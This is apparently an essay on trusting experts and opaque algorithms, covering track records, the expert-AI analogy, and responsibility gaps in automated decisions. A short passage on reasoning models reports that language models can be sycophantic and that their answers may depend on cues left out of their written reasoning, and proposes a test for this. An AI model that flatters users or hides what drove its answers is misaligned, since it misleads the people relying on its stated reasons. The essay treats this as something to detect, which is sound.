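Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, and they are also the most direct answer to Socrates. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Goldman calls this statement "esoteric" now, meaning that only experts can assess it, but it will become "exoteric", or open to everyone, on the day, when anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is true. A novice who records an astronomer's predictions and checks which come true can learn that the astronomer has some way of getting right answers, without learning anything about orbits.

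Judging experts by their past predictions works best when the predictions are hard to get right by luck. Someone who guessed the day of the year for three eclipses would get all three right about once in 49 million attempts (365 × 365 × 365). Correct yes-or-no predictions are much weaker evidence. If a thousand people toss coins to predict whether a share price will rise, about 31 of them will be right five times running, and they are the ones who will advertise their results. The novice therefore needs to see all of an expert's predictions, including the wrong ones, as recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

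Repairs offer a similar check. A family that doesn't know what is wrong with its air conditioning can feel whether it works after the engineer leaves. Goldman adds that the repaired system has to recover faster than an untreated one would. This is harder to establish in medicine, because many patients get better whatever the doctor does.

Levy uses the example of a car mechanic to show a further limit. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, a driver would have to compare the advice that many mechanics give to similar drivers. Similarly, a patient has to decide whether to accept her surgeon's recommendation to operate. Recovering from the operation gives her evidence that he operates well, but little evidence that he was right to recommend it.

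Many experts have no track record that an outsider can assess. Grundmann observes that historians, mathematicians and philosophers do not make predictions that outsiders can check, and that scientists confirm many of theirs in laboratories, with results that laypeople often could not understand. Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often a witness has been right (courts apply their own tests before they let an expert testify). But he argues that once some experts have proved themselves on predictions that anyone can verify, it is reasonable to give some trust to the people they train and the colleagues they recommend. Trust in credentials and in agreement among experts then rests partly on verified predictions.

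### Where trust has to start

Levy accepts that people use all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence, and sensibly so. But he argues that using them to settle a real dispute takes expertise that novices lack. A novice who tries is like a virologist who pronounces on the economics of lockdowns. According to Levy, people actually extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will accept the experts those universities endorse. A climate sceptic who trusts different institutions will accept the experts they endorse, and may check credentials and funding just as carefully. Levy concludes that philosophers have little useful advice to offer novices. He would rather change novices' surroundings, for example by ensuring that more reliable news sources reach more people.

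Grundmann suggests that laypeople start by treating members of the scientific community as experts, because science at its best selects for talent and rewards criticism. They should then accept the view on which most of those scientists agree. They should stop deferring if they discover that science has broken down, as it did in the Soviet Union when the state suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories. Levy's sceptic would answer that climate science has already broken down, and a novice would find it hard to prove otherwise.

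Levy is persuasive about long public disputes, especially those in which well-funded people try to confuse the evidence. But he also observes that where a track record is easy to read, the dispute has usually ended. Much of the advice that decision-makers take is on such settled questions. Unlike a newspaper reader, a minister can require her forecasters to publish their predictions in advance. She can also commission two teams and keep each from seeing the other's drafts, which creates the independence that she would struggle to detect from outside.

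Giubilini and colleagues argue that openness about disagreement and uncertainty is an essential part of being an expert, insofar as it helps to preserve public trust. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, replies that the claim "expertise requires trust" is obvious if it means that experts must be trustworthy, but false if it means that other people must actually trust them. A brilliant researcher who communicates badly is still an expert, even if no politician listens to her. This matters to decision-makers because an adviser's popularity is not one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence.

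Di Nucci's account of trustworthiness is too simple because it doesn't separate expertise from honesty. He says that a scientist who has sold his expertise to a drug company is no longer a true expert. But a bribed chemist still knows chemistry, even though he is no longer honest. A decision-maker therefore has to ask both whether an adviser knows the answer and whether he will say what he knows. A good record on matters where the adviser had nothing to gain is better evidence of his knowledge than of his honesty.

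### What the minister has to find out

If Hardwig and Goldman are right, the minister has to understand why she should believe the people who say that the vaccine produces immunity, but not how it does so. She might know that the same group's earlier forecasts came true, and that a second committee reached its conclusion from the trial data rather than from the first committee's summary. She can grasp these facts about people and institutions without scientific training, and if she gets them wrong, a journalist or an opposition politician can show it.

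Her grounds for relying on an expert also have to fit the question. Köhler's standing as a chest specialist was a reason to believe him about lungs, but a much weaker reason to believe him about the epidemiology of nitrogen oxides.

Some questions also require the adviser to learn from the person being advised. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a family doctor about an illness. A non-physicist has nothing to tell Higgs, but a patient has evidence her doctor lacks, such as what her symptoms feel like. The doctor needs that evidence to advise her well, and she will know whether he asked for it, even though she may be unable to follow his reasoning.

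## Whether an algorithm can take the expert's place

If a minister may believe an immunologist whose work she cannot check, perhaps a child welfare supervisor may believe a model on the same terms. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people may sometimes rely on opaque algorithms in this way. The argument is an analogy:

1. It is reasonable to rely on human experts whose reasoning one cannot follow, given good grounds for thinking that they are experts.
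2. Some opaque algorithms resemble these experts in the respects that make the reliance reasonable.
3. So it can be reasonable to rely on those algorithms too.

Hardwig and Goldman defend the first premise. Most of the dispute is about the second, because people disagree about which respects matter.

### Ross's conditions

Ross thinks people who demand transparency mostly want to know whether a system is trustworthy. A patient cannot follow her doctor's reasoning, but medical schools and licensing boards vouch for the doctor's skill. If similar institutions could vouch for an algorithm, people would know it was trustworthy without having to follow its reasoning. Ross also thinks the algorithm's lack of good intentions would not matter much, because trust in doctors rests mainly on their expertise and the institutions that verify it.

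This doesn't make opacity harmless. Where a decision could do real harm, Ross adapts Hardwig's account of deference into three conditions for using an opaque model:

1. No human or transparent model has performed the task on the scale planned for the opaque one.
2. No transparent model could in practice do the task.
3. People cannot satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time that the task allows, and this is a real inability rather than a refusal to spend the money.

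The Colorado risk score fails all three. The county's teams were already sorting every call, the score comes from a logistic regression that anyone with the weights could follow, and a confidentiality agreement keeps the weights secret. The county could meet the objection by publishing the weights. Ross accepts that many opaque systems now in use would also fail.

Ross also suggests three questions for anyone considering such a system. Does the decision risk causing harm? Could a transparent process do the task equally well, judged on fairness as well as accuracy? Do the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone?

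The last question should include a probability. Suppose success gains 10 units, failure loses 9, and doing nothing loses little. The system passes even if it fails nine times in ten, which gives an expected loss of 7.1 units (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 9). A system whose failures lose 50 units does not pass, even if it fails only once in a hundred uses and has an expected gain of 9.4. Ross adds that an acceptable system must be reliable. This requirement excludes the first system, but the second still doesn't pass.

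### Lithium and the loan officer

Doctors gave patients aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that doctors need not understand a tool that demonstrably helps. He called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk to patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote this argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* to answer it. They note that it has some support from research with citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to put explanation above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

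Critics of the lithium example reply that a doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still explain to a patient why she chose it for him. His moods are unstable, the trials included people of his age, and she can look up how many of them improved. If a black box recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about him led to the recommendation.

London's supporters could answer that a hospital can test an algorithm as it would test a drug, by comparing patients whose doctors receive its recommendations with patients whose doctors do not. Such a trial would be excellent evidence. But lithium is the same substance for everyone who takes it, whereas an algorithm may recommend surgery for one patient and rest for another. A good average result could conceal a group of patients for whom the recommendations are bad. Drug trials have this problem too, but a doctor usually has some idea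 of who might react badly to a drug. With a black box, she may not know which patients are likely to get bad recommendations.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine should not ban opaque systems, but they deny that the more accurate system is always better, because a diagnosis does not help a patient until someone acts on it. Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80 percent of cases. A black box is right in 95 percent, but doctors distrust it and follow it only half the time, so they are right in 87.5 percent. A simpler model is right in 90 percent, and doctors who can see its reasons follow it 95 percent of the time, so they are right in 89.5 percent. The figures are invented, and the comparison holds only if doctors are as likely to reject good advice as bad and continue to distrust the black box. If training could remove that distrust, the black box would lead to more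 correct diagnoses than the simpler model.

It may not always be necessary to choose between a simple model and an accurate one. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match complex ones, especially on structured records whose entries have a natural meaning. London's argument is strongest where nobody has built a simple model that works as well.

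Another defence of algorithms starts from how poorly people understand themselves. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant is more likely to get a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The credit checker may sincerely give some other reason, because people often mistake their own motives and invent explanations afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics of algorithms apply a double standard when they demand a view of the machine's inner workings that no human could give of her own.

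They support a right to explanation and don't conclude that a machine may decide without reasons. They think the explanation should resemble a judge's, which cites considerations and leaves out the workings of the judge's brain. Of the five things an official might understand, they require the reasons for the output but not the inner workings, so a bare score of 15 would not satisfy them.

Lawyers who defend a right to a human decision often appeal to opacity as well, arguing that machines cannot give the necessary kind of explanation. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, counts this among their strongest arguments but gives a reason to doubt it. According to Ross, however, Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that it is appropriate to hold machines to a higher standard than humans, even if this is a double standard.

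Scale is one reason to test algorithms more strictly than people. An applicant rejected by a loan officer who dislikes beards can try another officer, who may not share the prejudice. If a bank's model marks down people from certain postcodes, it does so at every branch. But this uniformity also makes the model easier to test. An auditor can submit the same application twice with only the postcode changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first one. Together these points justify stricter testing, but they don't show that every user must be able to follow the calculation.

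### Who answers for the model

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reject the analogy's second premise because they think that expertise requires understanding and that AI systems lack it. If expertise means only being markedly better than others at getting right answers, a sufficiently accurate algorithm has it by definition, so part of the disagreement is about what "expertise" means. But understanding also helps people with cases unlike those they have met before. A pharmacologist who knows how the body clears a drug will hesitate to give it to a patient with failing kidneys, even if no such patient took part in the trials. The Colorado model, by contrast, cannot adjust a score for a shocking allegation.

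Ferrario and colleagues think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her work can form a "hybrid" expert with it. A modest example is a supervisor who knows that the score omits the allegation and reads the allegation herself. The person must bring some competence of her own, so a hybrid offers little to someone who uses the machine because she has none.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, is more concerned with responsibility. Scientists in teams like Hardwig's 99 physicists have to trust one another to be careful and honest. Koskinen distinguishes this trust from mere reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays the team and a broken thermometer does not. According to the view Koskinen finds in the literature, scientists may rely on an instrument they do not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands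 it and takes responsibility for it. Scientists who use an essentially opaque model cannot meet this condition, because nobody understands the model well enough to properly vouch for it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers this question with the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists rely on its predictions although nobody can say everything it learned in training. In 2020 its developers entered it in a blind contest, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Ortmann argues that reliance on a model should depend on whether convincing tests have shown it to be reliable for the use in question, and whether the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust. Scientists still need trustworthy colleagues to test the model, but those colleagues don't need to understand it.

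Other defenders reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies to Koskinen that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing, and that science cannot avoid some uncertainty because any inference from evidence to a general conclusion may be wrong. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) uses AlphaFold to present three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions are scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper rejects the third claim and holds that a community can have scientific knowledge that no individual could explain.

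Ortmann's reply to Koskinen is convincing for proteins, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape without using AlphaFold2. Child welfare has no equivalent measurement. Removals are the agency's own decisions, and hospital records capture only some of the harm done to children. Even testers as honest and careful as Ortmann could wish would have only such flawed measures to test an algorithm against.

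Good test results also leave doubt about the case at hand. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* discusses an opaque system that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return. A doctor who relies on it may not know the patient's risk, because AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check the prediction, and a mistake could be disastrous. A human oncologist can also be wrong, but one who has confused two patients' files will probably say something that sounds odd, whereas a model given the wrong patient's data returns a number that looks like any other. *Trustworthy AI* makes the related point that machine classifications differ so much from human judgements that they can provide weaker justification than they seem to. Two advisers may each be right 95 times in 100. If one errs only on cases that everyone finds hard, and the other sometimes errs on easy ones for no visible reason,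 a user will know when to seek a second opinion on the first adviser's answers but not on the second's.

In 2026 the dispute turned to the analogy between experts and AI systems. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that the two deserve the same blind trust merely because both are somewhat opaque. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already argued that scientists' reliance on deep learning rests on principles new to philosophy.

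Boisseau is right that shared opacity proves nothing, since a quack's reasoning is opaque too. But Goldman and Ross ask which checks a layperson can make from outside, and neither recommends blind trust in human experts. We can ask the same question about a machine without first deciding what kind of thing it is. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends something close to this: that philosophers treat an AI system as if it were a human witness where the comparison helps them answer a question, while keeping track of the differences.

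### Checking a machine from outside

A risk score comes without arguments, but Goldman's other four kinds of evidence (agreement, credentials, interests and track records) apply to machines in some form, and track records apply best.

In a 2021 paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Juan Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma argue that validation and past performance can show a medical algorithm to be reliable even if nobody can follow how it works. But they do not think the algorithm should replace the physician.

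An algorithm can have a far more thorough track record than a person. A hospital can run a model on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon and count its mistakes, but it couldn't test a surgeon that way. However, the record applies only to one version of the model in one setting. A score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance of removal in one Colorado county but 35 percent in Douglas County, so a supervisor who moved from one to the other would have to relearn the scale. An agency that buys a model should therefore compare the model's predictions with what happened to people in the agency's own files.

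Small agencies will find this hard. Suppose Douglas County checks its figure against 40 children who scored 20. If 35 percent is correct, the county should expect 14 removals, but chance could easily produce anything from 8 to 20. It might count 19, the number expected if the other county's 48 percent were correct, and still be unable to tell which figure was right. With 1,000 such children, the likely range would narrow to about 320 to 380 removals, or 32 to 38 percent.

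Using a model can also make its accuracy harder to judge. If a family gets a high risk score, the agency may send an investigator, who may find grounds for removing a child that nobody would otherwise have found. The prediction then looks correct partly because someone acted on it, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on an eclipse. The agency can avoid this problem by testing the model on records from before it adopted the model, but those records become less relevant every year.

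Ross worries that AI has too short a history for people to know which ways of certifying it work. She tentatively suggests measuring that history in epochs instead of years. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a network can complete many of them quickly. Epochs are a poor substitute for years because only new cases add to a track record. Each epoch repeats the same examples, and too many can leave a network fitted to the peculiarities of those examples.

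The standards that engineering bodies write for AI, several of which Ross lists, are a counterpart to professional credentials. A certificate for a model should be narrower than a medical licence, because a doctor can recognise when a case is beyond her. It should name the version, the task and the population on which someone tested the model. Professions also withdraw credentials, as when a court disbars a lawyer. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a public record of incidents, from which one hospital could learn that another had caught the same version making a dangerous mistake. Such a record would miss the mistakes that nobody notices, for example when a score leads an agency to dismiss a report about a child who then suffers without anyone finding out.

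A model has no career to protect, but its seller has a commercial interest in how well it appears to perform. Goldman cites a gap between company-funded and nonprofit drug studies, which is a reason to prefer an independent audit to the vendor's own figures. Auditors can look for errors that fall mainly on one group, and can change one fact in a file to see whether the result changes. Language models can also be sycophantic, as Bell mentions, tending to tell users what they want to hear. An official can reduce that risk by asking for an assessment before revealing her own opinion, as she might with a junior colleague.

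Agreement between models, like agreement between experts, is weak evidence that they are right unless they make their mistakes independently. Ross suggests building several opaque models with different designs and different training data, and checking whether they agree. But if two companies train their models on the same agency's past removals, both models will reproduce many of that agency's habits, even if their designs differ.

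### Models that give their reasons

Unlike a risk score, many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Zohny's April 2025 post *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* discusses AMIE, a Google system for medical consultations. One part of AMIE talks to the patient, and another works through the case and recommends what to do next. The second part lists the concerns and options it has considered and cites clinical guidelines that a doctor can look up. Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency", as distinct from insight into the system's internal workings, and notes that human doctors often act on intuitions they cannot fully put into words.

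In a blinded study with simulated patients, reviewers found that 89 to 93 percent of AMIE's treatment recommendations fitted clinical guidelines, depending on the visit, compared with 75 to 81 percent for primary care physicians. Reviewers preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their families in 42 percent of cases and the physician's in 8 percent, and had no preference in the rest. These results are strong evidence that AMIE writes good plans, but they do not show that the reasoning it displays produced those plans.

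Zohny cites research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that a model's answer may depend on cues that do not appear in its written reasoning. An agency could test its own language model for this by giving it a family's file twice, the second time with a note that a senior official favours an investigation. If the recommendation changes and the written reasoning leaves out the note, the stated reasons do not explain the change. Writing out its reasoning can still help a model. Zohny reports that models that reason in writing made up facts in 0.7 percent of cases in a medical setting, compared with more than 5 percent for models that do not.

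The reasons a system gives can sometimes justify its recommendation even if something else caused it. If AMIE recommends a blood test and cites a guideline, the doctor can open the guideline, check whether it covers her patient, and if it does, order the test for that reason. Zohny therefore suggests that the citations may deserve more weight than the appearance of careful thought. Guidelines can be wrong or fail to fit an unusual patient, but a doctor has the training to notice.

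A layperson gains less than an expert from reading a system's reasoning. Goldman's warning about skilled debaters applies even more to a system that can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds. A supervisor with no medical training can check whether a hospital visit mentioned in the reasoning took place, but she may have to trust the system's judgment that the injury was suspicious.

Even an official who checks every stated reason can miss a bias. Suppose a rich family and a poor family have similar histories, including an earlier report that led nowhere. A language model recommends closing the rich family's case because the earlier report led nowhere. It recommends investigating the poor family because there was an earlier report, and leaves out that this one led nowhere too. Each explanation is accurate and sounds sensible on its own. An official who reads one file at a time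 will not see the difference in treatment, but an auditor who compares several hundred files might.

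## The argument that the decider must have the reasons

When an auditor finds that a system has treated poor families worse than rich ones, the families will want to know who is responsible. But the officials followed the system's advice in good faith, and the developers never saw the files. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that it arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

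Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the best way to close such gaps is often to give the decider the system's reasons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a serious decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is responsible for it.
2. Often the only person who can be responsible is someone who makes that particular decision, with the system as an adviser.
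3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, including whatever makes it wrong.
4. Someone who relies on an opaque recommendation is often not in that position unless she has an explanation of it.
5. The most suitable kind is a reason explanation, which states the considerations that count in favour of an output, as the system treated them.
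6. So deciders who rely on opaque systems often need reason explanations.

A person is "responsible" here if it would be fitting to blame her for a bad decision or praise her for a good one. This is more than answerability, which means that others can properly ask her to justify her decision. Baum and colleagues accept exceptions to their conclusion, such as film recommendations, which matter too little, and self-driving cars, which may not have time to hand a decision to a person and explain it.

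### Herbert and April

April, a Black woman, has applied for an important management job. If Herbert, the hiring manager, rejects her because of her race and gender, he is to blame. But suppose his company instead uses a fully automated system, which ranks April last for the same bad reasons. The ranking wrongs her just as much, even though no person rejected her.

Suppose the company puts Herbert back in charge and has the system advise him. The system recommends rejecting April, again because of her race and gender. A watchdog has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased and follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues compare him to someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for turning on the light but not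 for the electrocution. Having a human make the decision therefore hasn't closed the responsibility gap.

An explanation could change this even if the system never used April's race directly. Suppose Herbert learns that her college, hobbies and postcode counted most against her. He may notice that the college is historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood are Black. He can then check how the system ranks similar candidates from elsewhere. He still can't be certain that the system discriminates, but he has grounds to suspect it.

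In another version of the case, Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among the best three, but the system does not. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language, and work experience abroad. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so the system may be right. It may have found that people with exactly this mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased. Herbert cannot tell which, and Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring badly, he would not know which choice would do it.

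They add that Herbert gains nothing from an unexplained recommendation that matches his own view, and cannot use one that doesn't. The first claim is too strong, since agreement from a reliable source should make him more confident. But advice could improve his decision most when it differs from what he already thinks.

If Herbert had the system's reasons, he could find out where he and the system disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as how many years April has worked, which he can look up. Or they may accept the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also as a sign that April lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks it shows that her family has useful connections. If he learned only that the system would have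 recommended April without the bribe, he would not know whether the bribe had counted against her degree or her integrity, and he might agree with one objection but not the other.

### Whether there must be someone to blame

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a responsible person. People who expect blame take more care, and someone who has suffered discrimination should be able to resent a person for it and demand an apology. The researchers contrast April, who was harmed by a system that many people helped to build and run, with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to blame.

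*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who doubt that such gaps are a real problem "deflationists". They think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. The company could apologise to April, reconsider her application and compensate her without finding an individual at fault. The law can also make a company liable for damage that was nobody's fault, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. April might still want someone to resent, but if everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves her resentment, and her wish for a culprit doesn't give the company a reason to blame someone.

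Herbert's explanation is better used to prevent a wrong than to make him a fitting target for blame. If it shows him that the system marked April down for her race, and he is a decent man, he will keep her on the list and there will be nothing to blame him for. The first premise is more plausible as the claim that someone should be in a position to prevent serious wrongs, and the rest of the argument still works with that change.

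The change also guards against organisations making scapegoats of human overseers. *Don't blame me* (2026) warns of this danger and recommends giving overseers both an understanding of the situation and a real chance to prevent bad outcomes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Baum and colleagues call the operator, who was supposed to intervene in an emergency, the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. A company could keep someone in that role mainly to have an obvious person to blame.

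### The people who built or bought the system

If the developers or the company can be responsible for what happened to April, Herbert may not need to be. Baum and colleagues see three obstacles to holding them responsible. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is at fault. Developers often cannot foresee a particular bad output, partly because their data may not record characteristics they need to test for bias, such as sexual orientation. And even the least biased system anyone could build may fail a few people, in which case its developers did nothing wrong.

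The foresight obstacle is weaker than it looks. A restaurant that stores chicken badly is responsible when a diner falls ill, even though nobody there could have predicted which diner. Similarly, the developer could not have foreseen April's rejection, but could have foreseen that a hiring system might disadvantage Black women. The developer could have tested the system with pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting race or gender, and the company could have asked for the results before buying it. Some philosophers go further and accept that people can be responsible without being at fault. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions Goetze's proposal that people can bear vicarious responsibility for systems with which they are morally entangled. Parents perhaps feel this kind of responsibility for a window their child has broken.

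Builders and buyers can therefore answer for much of what a system does, especially patterns they could have tested for. But Baum and colleagues point out that making only the developers responsible would let hundreds of client companies use the product carelessly. Herbert, unlike the developers, will also be there when the system makes a rare mistake about April. The second premise holds for mistakes that only someone looking at the individual case could catch.

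### Knowing the odds

Suppose Herbert doesn't know the system's reasons but knows that it wrongly excludes 1 strong candidate in 20. If he follows it, he knowingly takes that risk and is responsible for doing so. A surgeon is responsible in the same way when she recommends an operation that she knows will harm some patients, though she can't tell which ones.

But the average may not show what Herbert most needs to know. The system might wrongly exclude 1 in 4 strong candidates who are Black women and 1 in 50 of the others. (This averages out at 1 in 20 if Black women make up about 13 percent of the strong candidates.) Herbert can't tell from the average that he is probably treating April unfairly. If he knows both rates, he has good reason to distrust her low ranking, even without an explanation of it. So the fourth premise is not true in general, because a decider can sometimes learn from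 the error rates for separate groups what he would have learned from an explanation.

Track records can also settle some disagreements. Suppose Herbert is right 70 percent of the time about whether a candidate belongs in the top three, the system is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one is right. The system is right and Herbert wrong in 27 percent of all cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true in 7 percent (0.7 × 0.1). The system is therefore right in about 79 percent of their disagreements (27 ÷ 34), so following it would not be arbitrary.

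Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that the two records may be equally good, in which case the odds are even. They add that a record can be hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant, because the company rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Without good records, Herbert has to compare reasons or guess.

But he may not need all of the system's reasons. If he favours April because of a phone call with her former employer, and knows that the system uses only written applications, he can tell that its output does not reflect his best evidence. Knowing where an output applies is often enough to resolve such disagreements.

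### Whether the argument proves too much

A minister who relies on an immunologist may be no better placed than Herbert. She cannot follow the science, so if the advice is wrong, she will not know that she is approving a harmful vaccine. If Herbert needs the system's reasons, the minister would seem to need the immunologist's, and nearly all the reliance on experts that Hardwig defends would be irresponsible.

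Baum and colleagues say that human experts give reasons for their recommendations, and that systems should do the same. But the minister could not weigh most of those reasons if she heard them. Human reasons can also mislead, because irrelevant features can unconsciously influence people's judgements, as Peters points out about scientists.

A better reply is that human experts can be responsible for their own advice. If the immunologist ignored a trial that went badly, people can blame him, so someone can be responsible even if the minister did not know. People cannot blame an algorithm in the same way. This reply defends most reliance on human experts, but it also partly defends reliance on an algorithm if identifiable people have tested it and vouched for it.

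The argument also depends on whether the decider can weigh the reasons. Herbert hired people competently before the system arrived, and he can judge whether a year abroad matters for this job. The minister has no view of her own about immunology that the advice could contradict. Reason explanations are most useful to deciders who can weigh the reasons, such as a doctor reading a diagnosis or a supervisor reading a family's file. A decider who can't weigh them needs other grounds for trust.

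### Owing someone an answer

Even if nobody is to blame, a person affected by a decision may deserve a justification. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats responsibility as a practice of giving reasons to everyone whom one's actions affect. On this view, the company cannot answer April by saying "the system said so", because that explains where the recommendation came from but not why the company should have acted on it. Buddeberg adds that if nobody understands how a system reaches its conclusions, a human intermediary can at best explain why people chose to use it.

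Medicine is a harder case because two people share the decision. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses a woman with breast cancer whose doctor consults an opaque system. The system recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it recommends this operation over less drastic treatments. Holm accepts that accuracy may sometimes be enough for a doctor to defer. But if doctor and patient are supposed to deliberate together, the patient needs to know why the treatment suits her, so she can weigh that against what matters in her life.

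The most direct objection is that answerability demands explanations that are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* makes this argument and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. If a system makes fewer unfair decisions than the managers it replaces, applicants as a group are better off with it, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

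Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that outcomes depend partly on whether people can get mistakes corrected. Someone may accept all the facts in her file and still dispute what follows from them. A mother may agree that the agency has had four reports about her, but object that they should count for little because her former partner made them all. She can't make that objection unless she knows that the reports counted against her. (Whether explanations also help deciders to spot mistakes is a matter for experiments.)

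Buijsman also argues that people need an explanation of the final decision, which may not require explaining the system. In one arrangement, an insurer automatically pays claims that a system scores highly enough, and an employee examines the rest without the system's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee why. In another, a system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the results and can explain it without mentioning the system.

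This is a good way to use an opaque adviser, but it leaves some questions open. A patient whose infection went unnoticed may want to know why nobody ordered the test that would have found it, and the answer may be that the system did not suggest it. The arrangement also doesn't help the woman with breast cancer, because her doctor has received a recommendation for the decision they have to make. Buijsman advises against using opaque systems for recommendations of that kind.

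### Decisions that are not one's own

Explanations may also matter for the decider's own sake. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon 2025) holds that they enhance decision-makers' autonomy as well as giving other people grounds for trust. A decision doesn't seem fully one's own if one doesn't grasp the reasons for it. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* develops a version of this worry that concerns values more than reasons. In Karlan's sense, a decision is authentic if it fits the ideals that the decider sincerely accepts on reflection.

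Karlan gives the example of Hallie, a hiring manager who is committed to hiring fairly and has more than 250 applications to sort. A filtering program reduces the pile to 15, she interviews six people, and the one she hires does well. But the program may have discarded equally good candidates because of features associated with their race or sex. If so, Hallie has acted against her own values without knowing it. When she asks the vendor how the program works, the vendor says this is a business secret. If she had used a human assistant, she could have asked him why the surviving applicants all had white-sounding names. If he had replied that he wanted the "right kind of people", she could have ignored his list.

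Karlan also describes a version of Hallie who doesn't care about fairness and is happy with the assistant's answer. Her decision is authentic but has no other merit. Authenticity is therefore a weak reason to demand explanations from officials. A supervisor in child protection should follow the law and the needs of the child, even when these conflict with her personal ideals. The argument matters more for a patient or a student choosing a career, whose own values should determine the choice.

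Understanding the reasons doesn't guarantee authenticity either. In another of Karlan's cases, a doctor called Dahlia is committed to following her patients' wishes. A program predicts from an unconscious patient's condition and background that she would want aggressive treatment, and Dahlia provides it. The patient recovers, faces a life of painful complications, and tells Dahlia that she would have refused. Dahlia acted against her own commitment, though she could not have known it. The prediction would still have been wrong even if the program had shown her exactly which facts led to it.

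Karlan thinks people can often avoid inauthentic decisions by learning about a system from the outside. If Hallie had known that independent audits found programs like hers unfair, she could have used hers more cautiously or not at all. Karlan admits that she could not fully verify from such general knowledge that a particular program matches her values.

### What citizens must be able to check

A decider's private understanding does not help the public, who may need to know whether an agency is using its power properly. Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern others must do so by proper procedures and with a right to govern, which in a democracy comes from the citizens. Under what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent citizens must also be able to find out whether both conditions hold.

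To show why secrecy undermines authority, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. If she cannot show that she is a constable, it is doubtful that her order gives you any reason to obey. The town tried to give the constables authority but failed because it appointed them in secret.

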